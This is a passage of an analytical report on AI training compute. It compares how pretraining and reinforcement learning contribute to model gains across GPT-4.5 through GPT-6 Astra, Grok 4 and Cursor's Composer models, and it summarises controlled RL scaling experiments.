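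GPT-5 later did much better on tasks that benefit from reasoning. At medium effort it scored 87.2% on the mock AIME, according to AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025). GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the AIME, which is a different set of problems, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

OpenAI's table does not include GPT-4's scores, which we would need to see the effect of ten times the pretraining compute. Other tables don't fill the gap well. When Epoch AI compared the GPT generations, it could not obtain results for the original March 2023 model on GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 or the mock AIME, so it used versions from June 2023 and April 2024. The April 2024 version was already a substantial update.

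### Had pretraining stopped working?

People who said that pretraining had stalled could have meant that larger runs no longer improved models, that larger runs improved them less than spending the same money on RL would, or that developers wanted much larger runs but lacked the chips. Only the first would mean that the method itself had failed.

GPT-4 had seemed a different kind of system from GPT-3.5, but GPT-4.5 struck many users as only a slightly better GPT-4o. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster. When GPT-5 also looked like a modest step, Meta's François Fleuret wrote that "just scaling up is coming to an end", and the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote of diminishing returns. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* argues that earlier leaps had come from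 huge increases in compute, which GPT-5 did not have. It is right on this point, because GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 and so can't show what more compute would have done.

GPT-4.5 did have a large increase, but a smaller one than people were used to. On a logarithmic scale, its tenfold step is half of the hundredfold step between earlier GPT generations:

log(10) ÷ log(100) = 1 ÷ 2

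Nesov adds that many users were comparing GPT-4.5 not with GPT-4 but with newer models, some of which had better post-training and perhaps a third as much compute. A threefold increase should look unimpressive, and he considers it weak evidence of what the next hundredfold increase would bring.

METR's time horizons allow a rough test of the claim that GPT-4.5 was half a generation beyond GPT-4. By Epoch's comparison, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so half a generation on a logarithmic scale would be a factor of √36, or 6. METR's January 2026 table puts GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4.5's 30 minutes would be nearly nine times as long. That ratio is approximate because METR revised its tasks between the two estimates, but it doesn't suggest that progress stalled.

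tmychow tested the same claim with Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months of 2024, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, so the amount of compute varied much more than the methods did. tmychow fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute and extended it to GPT-4.5, which came out on the curve or above it.

This is better evidence than first impressions, but it has two weaknesses. The largest Llama model took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so tmychow had to extrapolate the curve to six times the largest compute in the data. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better methods. To allow for this, tmychow did a second version of the calculation, which assumes that methods improve efficiency fourfold a year. That is a factor of 16 over two years, compared with 10 from compute, so methods would account for slightly more than half of the expected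 gain over GPT-4.

The GPQA results are similar. Epoch found that, across developers, scores rose 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, GPT-4.5 should have scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o if GPT-4o used about as much compute as GPT-4, but it scored 18 points higher. Some of that gain may come from post-training, which OpenAI says it also scaled up for GPT-4.5, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute GPT-4o used.

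OpenAI's later disclosure of its pretraining loss shows GPT-4.5 well ahead of its contemporaries at predicting text and about level with the much later GPT-5.5, as thezvi notes. GPT-4.5 also scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA and nearly doubled GPT-4o's score on Aider, and neither benchmark mainly tests obscure facts. So pretraining had not stopped working, at least for this step. Some pessimists accept that larger models keep getting better at predicting text, but argue that the gains might come from material that matters less and less in practice, because GPT-4 had already learned from a large part of the world's books. Whether each tenfold increase was worth less to users than the last is harder to settle, because the benchmarks that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 were too easy to separate GPT-4 from GPT-4.5.

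### A cheaper way to improve

Epoch explains GPT-5 by comparing the compute needed to scale pretraining and post-training. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. From around September 2024, Epoch argues, they could gain at least as much by tripling post-training compute as by tripling pretraining compute. At the earlier ratio, tripling post-training adds only about 2% to total training compute, while tripling pretraining nearly triples the total.

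Epoch also estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. If the developer spends the $2 million on reasoning instead, it needs only $20 million of pretraining, and the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million.

The factor of ten matches Ho and Berg's central estimate and has the same weakness, since part of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead. The factor also varies by task. Reasoning could not have replaced GPT-4.5's pretraining on SimpleQA, where o3-mini scored 15%.

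For OpenAI's most valuable uses, however, o3-mini was clearly the better choice. It beat GPT-4.5 by 51 points on AIME and 23 on SWE-bench, and tmychow puts its price at a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's. At launch, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive" and said it was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. About six weeks later it announced that it would withdraw the model, and AI Stats, a database of models, lists support as ending on 14 July 2025.

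Epoch offers a practical explanation for why OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same RL as its smaller models. RL needs many experiments, which cost more and take longer on a large model because it is slow to run through its training tasks. It also needs good tasks and data, which take time to make. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Cheaper inference may have been another motive, though Epoch points out that OpenAI could also have trained a small model to imitate a large one. Pessimists instead saw OpenAI's neglect of its most expensive model as a sign that the company thought little of it.

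When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it described pretraining and reasoning as complementary and expected models like GPT-4.5 to be a stronger foundation for reasoning, so it doesn't seem to have given up on pretraining. To test that expectation, we would need a score for GPT-4.5 with the RL that o3 received. Without it, we can compare pretraining and RL as alternative ways to improve GPT-4o, but we can't tell how much each would have increased the gains from the other.

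RL's cost advantage was also temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that developers were increasing compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL that started at 1% of pretraining compute would catch up after eight months, and tripling it would then cost about as much as tripling pretraining. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made the same point, writing that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

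### Chips for the next step

By the old pattern, GPT-5 should have taken about 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, or more than 10²⁷ FLOP. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Simply scaling up GPT-4's run gives a larger number. A hundred times its 25,000 A100s, divided by three because an H100 is about three times as good, comes to roughly 800,000 chips running for months. (Part of the difference is that 100 times GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP or more, at least double the round figure.)

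Even at the lower number, the run would have taken up about 40% of OpenAI's chips, which it also needed for customers and experiments. Josh You told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible". The chips would also have had to work together, and only xAI's Colossus data centre was thought to be big enough to host such a run on a single site. Linking several sites is possible but less efficient.

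Nesov estimated that the largest training systems had about 24,000 A100s in 2022 and 100,000 H100s in 2024, and he expected 400,000 newer chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. On these figures, the chips' combined speed grows about twelvefold every two years, so a hundredfold increase takes nearly four years. Similarly, a hundredfold increase every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic. One every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth.

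The shortage may have affected RL on large models too. Rollouts need many reads from memory, so it helps to keep a model on chips with very fast connections between them. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1.5 terabytes of fast memory. Nesov guesses that an efficiently designed model slightly above GPT-4.5's scale would have 7 trillion parameters, or 7 terabytes in 8-bit numbers, and would need five such servers. Nvidia's newer GB200 racks join 72 chips and hold 13.7 terabytes, enough for the whole model, but they only began to arrive in large numbers in 2025.

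Hardware therefore explains well why nobody made the full hundredfold increase in compute that year. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had already completed a run the size of GPT-4.5's and could have done another. The relative cost of RL, including the difficulty of running it on a very large model, better explains that decision.

### Epoch's forecast for GPT-6

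In September 2025, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected RL to lose its cost advantage and new data centres to open, though it said shortages of data or RL tasks might hold developers back.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. The company said that it came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that these were Grace Blackwell chips, the generation in the new racks. OpenAI has given no FLOP figure, but Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the duration at 90 to 120 days. If that unconfirmed figure is right, the run took 216 to 288 million GPU-hours. At a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per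 second and 30 to 40% utilisation, this gives

6 × 10²⁶ to 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

or roughly two to four times GPT-4.5's compute. RL would lower the estimate, since it uses chips less efficiently. If half the GPU time went to RL at 10% utilisation and the other half to pretraining at 35%, the total would be 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra would fall to GPT-4.5's level only if nearly all of its run had been as inefficient as that RL.

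Epoch's forecast has therefore very probably come true. Its broader expectation, that training compute would return to its old growth rate, has so far been less accurate. Astra took perhaps 15 to 40 times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas at the old rate of 100 times per generation, GPT-6 would have taken 10,000 times as much. You's separate forecast, that no pretraining run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, is still compatible with these numbers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that 400,000 GPUs will be available for whatever comes next.

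An increase in total training compute doesn't show how OpenAI divided it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment together. Epoch had predicted only the total and left open whether further growth would come from pretraining or RL.

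## Grok 4 and Cursor's Composer: reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining

OpenAI has not said how it divided Astra's compute between pretraining and RL. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a rough division for Grok 4 in July 2025, and Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has given one for each of three versions of its coding model, Composer. In each case, the training after pretraining took about as much compute as pretraining, or more. By comparison, RL for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and preference tuning and RL for Olmo 3 Think took about 9% as many as all the training before them.

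### What xAI showed for Grok 4

At the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart with about equal amounts of pretraining and RL compute for the model, which Ord took as a sign that xAI had reached parity between the two. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. xAI attributes this scale to new infrastructure and methods, which it says made its training six times as compute-efficient, and to a large collection of new tasks with checkable answers. Its earlier tasks were mostly in mathematics and coding, and the new ones covered many more fields.

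xAI has not explained what the chart measures. If it compares GPU-hours, RL's share in FLOP would be lower, as it was for R1-Zero. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, and 35% for pretraining, equal GPU-hours would mean that RL took only 14 to 57% as many FLOP. Outsiders also don't know whether the RL total includes failed runs or the compute for grading answers.

xAI's comparisons of Grok 4 with earlier models are inconsistent. In its announcement, the company claimed "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously", but didn't say by whom. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo reports that Grok 4 used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. According to R&D World, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times the RL compute of any rival model, though xAI could hardly have known how much its rivals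 used. Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4.

Musk's second factor of ten can't describe total training compute if the chart is right. Commentators read the chart as showing equal pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4. Call that amount 1. Grok 4's RL then adds another 1, and Grok 3's RL, at a tenth of that, adds 0.1:

(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 1.8

Total compute less than doubled, so the tenfold increase must refer to RL alone. Equal pretraining would also be consistent with the two models sharing a base model, but xAI has not confirmed that they do.

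The gain from this RL is hard to isolate. R&D World contrasts earlier models' single-digit scores on Humanity's Last Exam with more than 50% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on each question. xAI also used RL to teach Grok 4 to run code and search the web, and its chart for this benchmark separately labels results without tools, with tools and with extra test-time compute. The 50.7% that xAI reports for Grok 4 Heavy on the text-only questions therefore reflects more RL, new tools and a much larger inference budget.

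### Composer beyond parity

Cursor's figures are more useful because two of its three updates kept the same base model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says Cursor built that version by scaling RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If post-training was nearly all RL and used only slightly more compute than pretraining, then RL for Composer 1 used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, a share similar to R1's.

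Nobody outside Cursor knows how much compute that was. When Composer 1 came out, as Willison noted, a Cursor researcher avoided questions about whether the company had started from an existing open model. The ratio still allows one inference, because the number of active parameters cancels out. Using 8 FLOP per parameter for each rollout token and 6 for each pretraining token,

RL share = (8 × rollout tokens) ÷ (6 × pretraining tokens)

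Parity therefore takes three rollout tokens for every four pretraining tokens. A model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek-V3, would need about 11 trillion rollout tokens, at least 50 times as many as R1-Zero generated. A base model pretrained on less text reaches parity with less RL, so a high RL share doesn't by itself mean a large RL run.

For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor switched its base model to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). By that estimate, Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute as the base. Composer 2.5, released in May, started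 from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's share of the compute at 85%, or 5.7 times the base.

Neither figure isolates RL's share, because Cursor also continued Kimi's pretraining, mostly on code, before starting RL. An experiment in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) suggests that this extra pretraining matters. Cursor continued a smaller Qwen model's pretraining by three different amounts, then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL. Versions that predicted code better before RL earned higher rewards after it.

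The table gives each version's gain over its predecessor in percentage points. Terminal-Bench tests command-line tasks, SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages, and CursorBench contains tasks from Cursor engineers' working sessions.

| Model | Training beyond the base, as a multiple of the base's compute | Same base as predecessor? | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench |
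|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | more than 1 | yes | +7.9 | +9.0 | +6.2 |
| Composer 2 | about 3 | no | +13.8 | +7.8 | +17.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | about 5.7 | yes | +7.6 | +6.1 | +11.0 |

The CursorBench gain for Composer 2.5 comes from a later, harder version of the test.

RL increased 20-fold from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5, or 1.3 tenfold steps, so the gains come to between 5 and 7 points per tenfold increase. Some of that may not come from the amount of RL, because Cursor also taught Composer 1.5 to summarise its work whenever it reached the limit of the text it can take in at once, which lets it continue with longer tasks.

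From Composer 2 to 2.5, Cursor's own training compute grew only 1.9-fold, but the gains were about as large, which is 22 to 40 points per tenfold increase. Robinson's "quarter" for the base's share of Composer 2's compute was a round number, but even if the share had been 30%, the rate would be at least 16 points. More compute alone is unlikely to explain such a sudden improvement in returns. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 and added a new kind of feedback, and both probably helped.

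In Cursor's harness, Composer 2 beats its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot reports higher scores for Kimi, which reduce the last two gains to 10.9 and 0.7 points. Cursor trained Composer in the same harness it used for testing, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with Cursor's tools. The gain is clearest on CursorBench, whose tasks closely resemble the training.

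Later models from the two companies changed too much at once to extend this series. Cursor went on to work with SpaceXAI, the AI division of xAI's parent company SpaceX. For Grok 4.5, Cursor says they used a new pretrained model, trained it further on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, and applied RL to problems that frontier models fail. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes another new, larger base model and a longer RL run on harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the score rose from 20.3% for Grok 4.6 to 38.0% for Grok 4.7, but Grok 4.7 ran at a higher effort setting. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark where both ran at high effort, the score rose from 65.2% to 71.0%, a smaller gain that still combines the effects of a larger base and more RL.

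### Why early reinforcement learning was nearly free

If RL takes a fraction s as much compute as pretraining, then multiplying RL by k, with pretraining unchanged, multiplies total training compute by

(1 + k × s) ÷ (1 + s)

The next table applies this to four successive tenfold increases, for a model whose pretraining cost $100 million.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute rises | Extra cost |
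|---|---|---|
| from 0.1% to 1% | 1.009 times | $0.9 million |
| from 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | $9 million |
| from 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | $90 million |
| from 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times | $900 million |

OpenAI's curves suggest that each of these steps adds roughly the same number of points. The first three together use about as much compute as one pretraining run, and the fourth uses nine times as much. Each step took ten times as much compute as the one before, so RL didn't become less efficient when its compute matched that of pretraining. The early steps used little compute compared with pretraining.

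Ord estimates that by October 2025 RL compute had grown about a millionfold while total training compute had at most doubled. He thinks another millionfold increase in RL compute would be worth about one GPT generation. Starting from equal RL and pretraining compute, that increase would multiply the total by about 500,000 (Ord rounds this up to a million). For xAI, it would mean replacing every GPU in Colossus with five new data centres the size of Colossus, then using five years of the world's electricity to train the model.

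The same formula applies to pretraining. At parity, ten times as much pretraining also multiplies the total by 5.5, so a developer has to choose by what each adds. Suppose that a tenfold increase in pretraining adds a points, a tenfold increase in RL adds b points, and the two gains simply add up. For a fixed budget, the highest score then comes from

RL compute ÷ pretraining compute = b ÷ a

If, as Ord guesses, RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, this ratio is one third. Under these assumptions, RL compute should keep growing, but only as fast as pretraining compute. Using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, or more, would be too much.

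xAI and Cursor may have had good reasons to spend more. Ord's ratio could be too pessimistic, and RL can teach skills, such as working with a company's own tools, that are rare in pretraining text. Cursor had a simpler reason with Composer 2, because Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining. Ten times as much RL costs Cursor nearly ten times as much whatever the share in the finished model, so for Cursor there was no large pretraining bill to make early RL look cheap.

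### One bit per rollout

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord gives a possible explanation for RL's poor returns. He compares how many bits of information pretraining and RL offer a model. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model finds out the correct next token at every position. Identifying one token among 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most that a model could learn from it. Some tokens are much more common than others, and knowing this reduces the figure to about 11 bits. A well-trained model can also guess a lot from the preceding text, which leaves about 3 bits per token. As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's capacity, which he puts at 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens and again gets 3. (The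 check is generous, since it counts about 30 bits of storage for each parameter.)

In RL with right-or-wrong answers, the model writes a whole rollout before it finds out whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the result contains

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, but only 0.47 when p is 90% and 0.08 when p is 99%. Tasks that the model nearly always solves, or nearly always fails, therefore teach it very little.

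| Training | Bits per token, at most | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 3 | 1 |
| RL with rollouts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 1/30,000 |
| RL with rollouts of 1 million tokens | 0.000001 | 1/3,000,000 |

Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable minimum for models of o1's era. The figure of one million tokens is his guess for long software tasks. He based it on METR's tests of o3, which allowed about 16 million tokens per task, including tokens the model only read. Composer 2.5's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which is between these two figures. RL looks slightly worse when measured per FLOP instead of per token.

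Ord tries to reconcile these numbers with the obvious improvements RL had made to models. He hypothesizes that RL can greatly improve a model on the tasks it practises but does little to broaden its abilities. DeepMind's game-playing systems reached superhuman strength through RL, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose as targets, so a higher score on one benchmark used to be a sign of improvement on other tasks. Ord expects this to become less true as RL grows.

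xAI's expansion of its tasks to many more fields fits that hypothesis, because a developer who can't rely on skills spreading has to train each one. It is weak evidence, though, since more varied tasks would help in any case. Composer can't test the idea with coding benchmarks alone. A better test would leave a subject out of RL entirely and see whether the model still improved at it.

The main objection to the information argument, which Ord acknowledges, is that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a solution works is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. If each of R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million rollouts was marked only right or wrong, the results contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, V3's pretraining offered about 4.4 × 10¹³ bits, roughly eight million times as many. Yet the RL raised the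 model's AIME score by 62 points, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model will improve on a chosen task.

In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, RL raised both the average score and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If the model had only learned to pick its best existing solutions more often, that chance should have stayed roughly flat. At least for coding and for the number of attempts Cursor tried, this is evidence against the idea that a few million bits are enough to make a model prefer methods it already knows but too few to teach it new ones.

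Developers can also supply more than one bit by rewarding partial success, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a reward. Cursor went further with Composer 2.5. When the model makes a mistake mid-rollout, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a short hint at that point. The hint changes the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, and the program then trains the model to produce the new probabilities without the hint. Unlike a single final reward, this gives the model feedback on individual tokens and shows where the mistake was. Cursor mainly describes using the method for tool errors, coding style and communication, so its account isn't yet evidence that such hints help a model solve harder problems.

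### The end of cheap scaling?

In October 2025, Ord predicted that cheap RL scaling had perhaps one more jump left. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close.

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute greatly raises the total. It is uncertain whether developers will still need ten times the RL compute to get the same gain. xAI claims a sixfold improvement in RL efficiency. With the same improvement, a developer at parity could get the effect of a tenfold increase by using 1.7 times the RL compute, which would raise total compute by only a third. Such improvements would let developers scale RL for a while without large increases in total compute, but each provides a one-time saving.

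Composer supports the prediction that compute growth would slow once RL reached the scale of pretraining more than it supports the prediction that progress would slow too. RL compute grew 20-fold up to Composer 1.5, where it exceeded pretraining compute. Between Composer 2 and 2.5, the compute for all of Cursor's own training grew less than twofold, but scores rose about as much as before.

It would be strong evidence against Ord if a developer already at parity got another large gain from the same base model, with the same number of tokens per task and less than twice the total training compute. Composer 2.5 comes close, since its total compute was only about 1.7 times that of Composer 2. However, Cursor also continued pretraining the base model, and its published gains don't hold the number of tokens equal. It would be evidence for Ord if gains shrank once developers could no longer increase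 RL faster than their total budgets, except when they also enlarged the base model or let it think longer. SpaceXAI enlarged the base model along with RL for Grok 4.7, but it might have done so only because it had more chips.

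## Controlled experiments on reinforcement-learning compute

SpaceXAI enlarged Grok's base model and its RL run in the same release, so outsiders can't tell what either change would have done alone. Researchers who train their own models can change one and keep the other fixed. Two studies ran controlled experiments at a large enough scale to fit formulas to the results. The first varied the method and amount of RL, mostly on a single base model, and the second varied pretraining and RL together.

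### A curve with a ceiling

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a team from Meta and several universities trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The team first fine-tuned it on chains of reasoning. At each RL step, the model then wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems, using up to about 14,000 tokens per answer. Every 100 steps, the team tested it on 1,000 problems held out of training.

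The share of correct answers followed the S-shaped curve introduced above, which can also be written as

(R − R₀) ÷ (A − R₀) = 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after C GPU-hours of RL, and the left-hand side is the fraction of the possible gain achieved by then. As before, R₀ is the share before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at half the gain, and B is the steepness.

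In the longest run, A was 0.645 and B was 1.7. With that value of B, a model has made 2% of its possible gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M and 98% at ten times M, so nearly all the improvement falls within a hundredfold range of compute. OpenAI's o3 chart rises over a 10,000-fold range. To fit it, the formula would need a B of only about a third if the chart's scores run from 0 to 100%. The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, but OpenAI may have added problems or improved its methods along the way.

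The estimated ceiling on accuracy depends on the type of curve used. When the team fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the first half of the longest run, the fit predicted that the model would eventually answer every problem correctly, but accuracy levelled off near 65%.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

The team tested most choices twice. It first changed them one at a time in a baseline similar to GRPO, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Then it combined the best choices into a recipe named ScaleRL and reverted them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The results of the two tests often differed.

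Numerical precision is an example. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that learn from them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduces this mismatch and raised the baseline's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The loss function, which determines how strongly training changes each token's probability, also affected the ceiling mainly in the baseline. Replacing the DAPO loss with the newer CISPO raised the baseline's ceiling by a large margin. Switching back to DAPO in the finished recipe left the ceiling about the same and lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

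| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout, with 17 billion active parameters) | much higher | beats the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | slower at first |
| More problems per training step | higher | slower at first |
| 32-bit numbers in the last layer | higher in the baseline, little change in the finished recipe | no clear gain in the baseline |
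| CISPO instead of DAPO | higher in the baseline, little change in the finished recipe | faster |
| Dropping problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time | higher in the baseline, little change in the finished recipe | slightly faster |
| Generating rollouts continuously instead of in separate batches | little change | much faster |
| More answers per problem, but fewer problems | little change | little change |

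Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences than that mean little.

A ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe. A weakness such as low precision can limit a model in one recipe and do no harm in a more stable one. But the changes at the top of the table raised the ceiling even when the rest of the recipe was good. The first row is the most important for this report's question. Scout's advantage comes from its size and pretraining, but anyone who looked only at how much each model improved during RL would credit it to RL.

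### How well early results predicted later ones

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the results over the next 50,000. The estimated ceiling hardly changed, from 0.645 with the first half of the data to 0.655 with all of it. For Scout, the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. In the runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the first 8,000 were enough to predict the rest.

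These predictions are good, but they extend the curve less than threefold, and each predicts the rest of a run from the start of that same run. They don't show that a small model's curve predicts a large model's. Comparing scores after a short test can also mislead a developer, because runs with few problems per step were ahead at first but ended up lower. The formula helps because it estimates a run's ceiling separately from how fast the run improves.

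The prediction method only works for stable runs. The baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its rollouts were reaching the length limit. The predictions are also for held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME, an outside benchmark, rose smoothly too, but in runs with few problems per step, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

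### When the problems run out

The training problems can also cause a plateau. As we saw with R1, GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. As the model improves, fewer problems in a fixed set produce a mix of right and wrong answers.

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, tested this with programs that generate new problems at adjustable levels of difficulty. Their method tracks which levels the model solves some of the time, trains on those, and varies them slightly to find harder ones. In one task, a 4-billion-parameter model had to calculate the probability of a result from rolling several dice. With methods that used a fixed set of difficulty levels, accuracy stopped improving after 100 to 200 training steps, and the best of them reached 33.3% after 500. The new method reached 71.8%, and accuracy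 was still rising late in training.

The model and the number of training steps were the same, so RL could take that base model past the lower plateau. The new problems had to be of the right difficulty, since drawing them at random gave only 23.4%. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise concludes that the returns to RL depend on how the base model and the problems interact, as well as on total compute. So A in the formula can underestimate what a base model could achieve with better problems.

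### Chess models from pretraining to RL

The Meta team said the next step was a scaling law covering pretraining, model size and RL data. In July 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* provided one covering pretraining and RL for small models that play chess. Chess works well here because a program can check every move and even tiny models can learn to play reasonably well. This made it practical to train models with many combinations of pretraining and RL.

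The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games from Lichess. The models learned to predict the next move, encoded as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. Fine-tuning then taught them to list several possible continuations before choosing a move, like a chain of thought for chess. In the RL stage, the models solved chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

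For the joint law, the researchers used 36 combinations of model size, pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They counted 10 FLOP per parameter for each RL token, which includes the reference copy of the model. The law is

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C ÷ 10²⁰)

Here C is RL compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen games. f(L) is the expected puzzle score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and g(N, T) is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

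Pretraining affects both terms. A lower loss raises f substantially. According to the published coefficients, reducing the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the score on medium-difficulty puzzles from 24% to 43% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. More pretraining tokens raise g, so the model gains more from each further increase in RL. Increasing model size also raises g, but the effect is weaker.

Pretraining loss correlated more strongly with the score after RL than before it. With 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the models' ranking by loss almost exactly matched their ranking by score (an absolute rank correlation of 0.99). The researchers also removed each combination in turn, fitted the law to the other 35 and predicted the missing one. The typical error was about 1 point using the measured loss and 2 points when they had to predict the loss too.

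The law uses a straight line for RL because most runs ended before their curves levelled off. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for the researchers to estimate a ceiling. Their ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. These models were the same size and went through the same kind of RL, so the difference in ceilings came from how long the researchers had pretrained them.

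### How to divide a fixed budget

With such a law, the researchers could search for the best way to use a fixed amount of compute without training every model. For budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP and 13 model sizes, they calculated the expected score for about 400 ways of dividing each budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where a model with 50 million parameters first became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where one with 680 million did.

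The previous section's rule that the ratio of RL to pretraining compute should equal b ÷ a helps explain the rise. That rule treated a and b, the points gained from a tenfold increase in pretraining and in RL, as constant. In chess, a falls as the pretraining loss approaches its minimum of about 0.41, and b rises because better-pretrained models learn faster from RL. Excluding the small amount of compute for fine-tuning, the best ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.39. Ord's guess for language models implied a ratio of one third, but the chess results can't confirm it.

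The measured runs show the same trend. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% at small compute budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, continuing pretraining worked better than starting RL early on a weak model.

The trend matters more than the exact percentages, because the score changes little near the best split. A developer could move some compute from one stage to the other and lose less than half a point.

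### Why the law doesn't extend to frontier budgets

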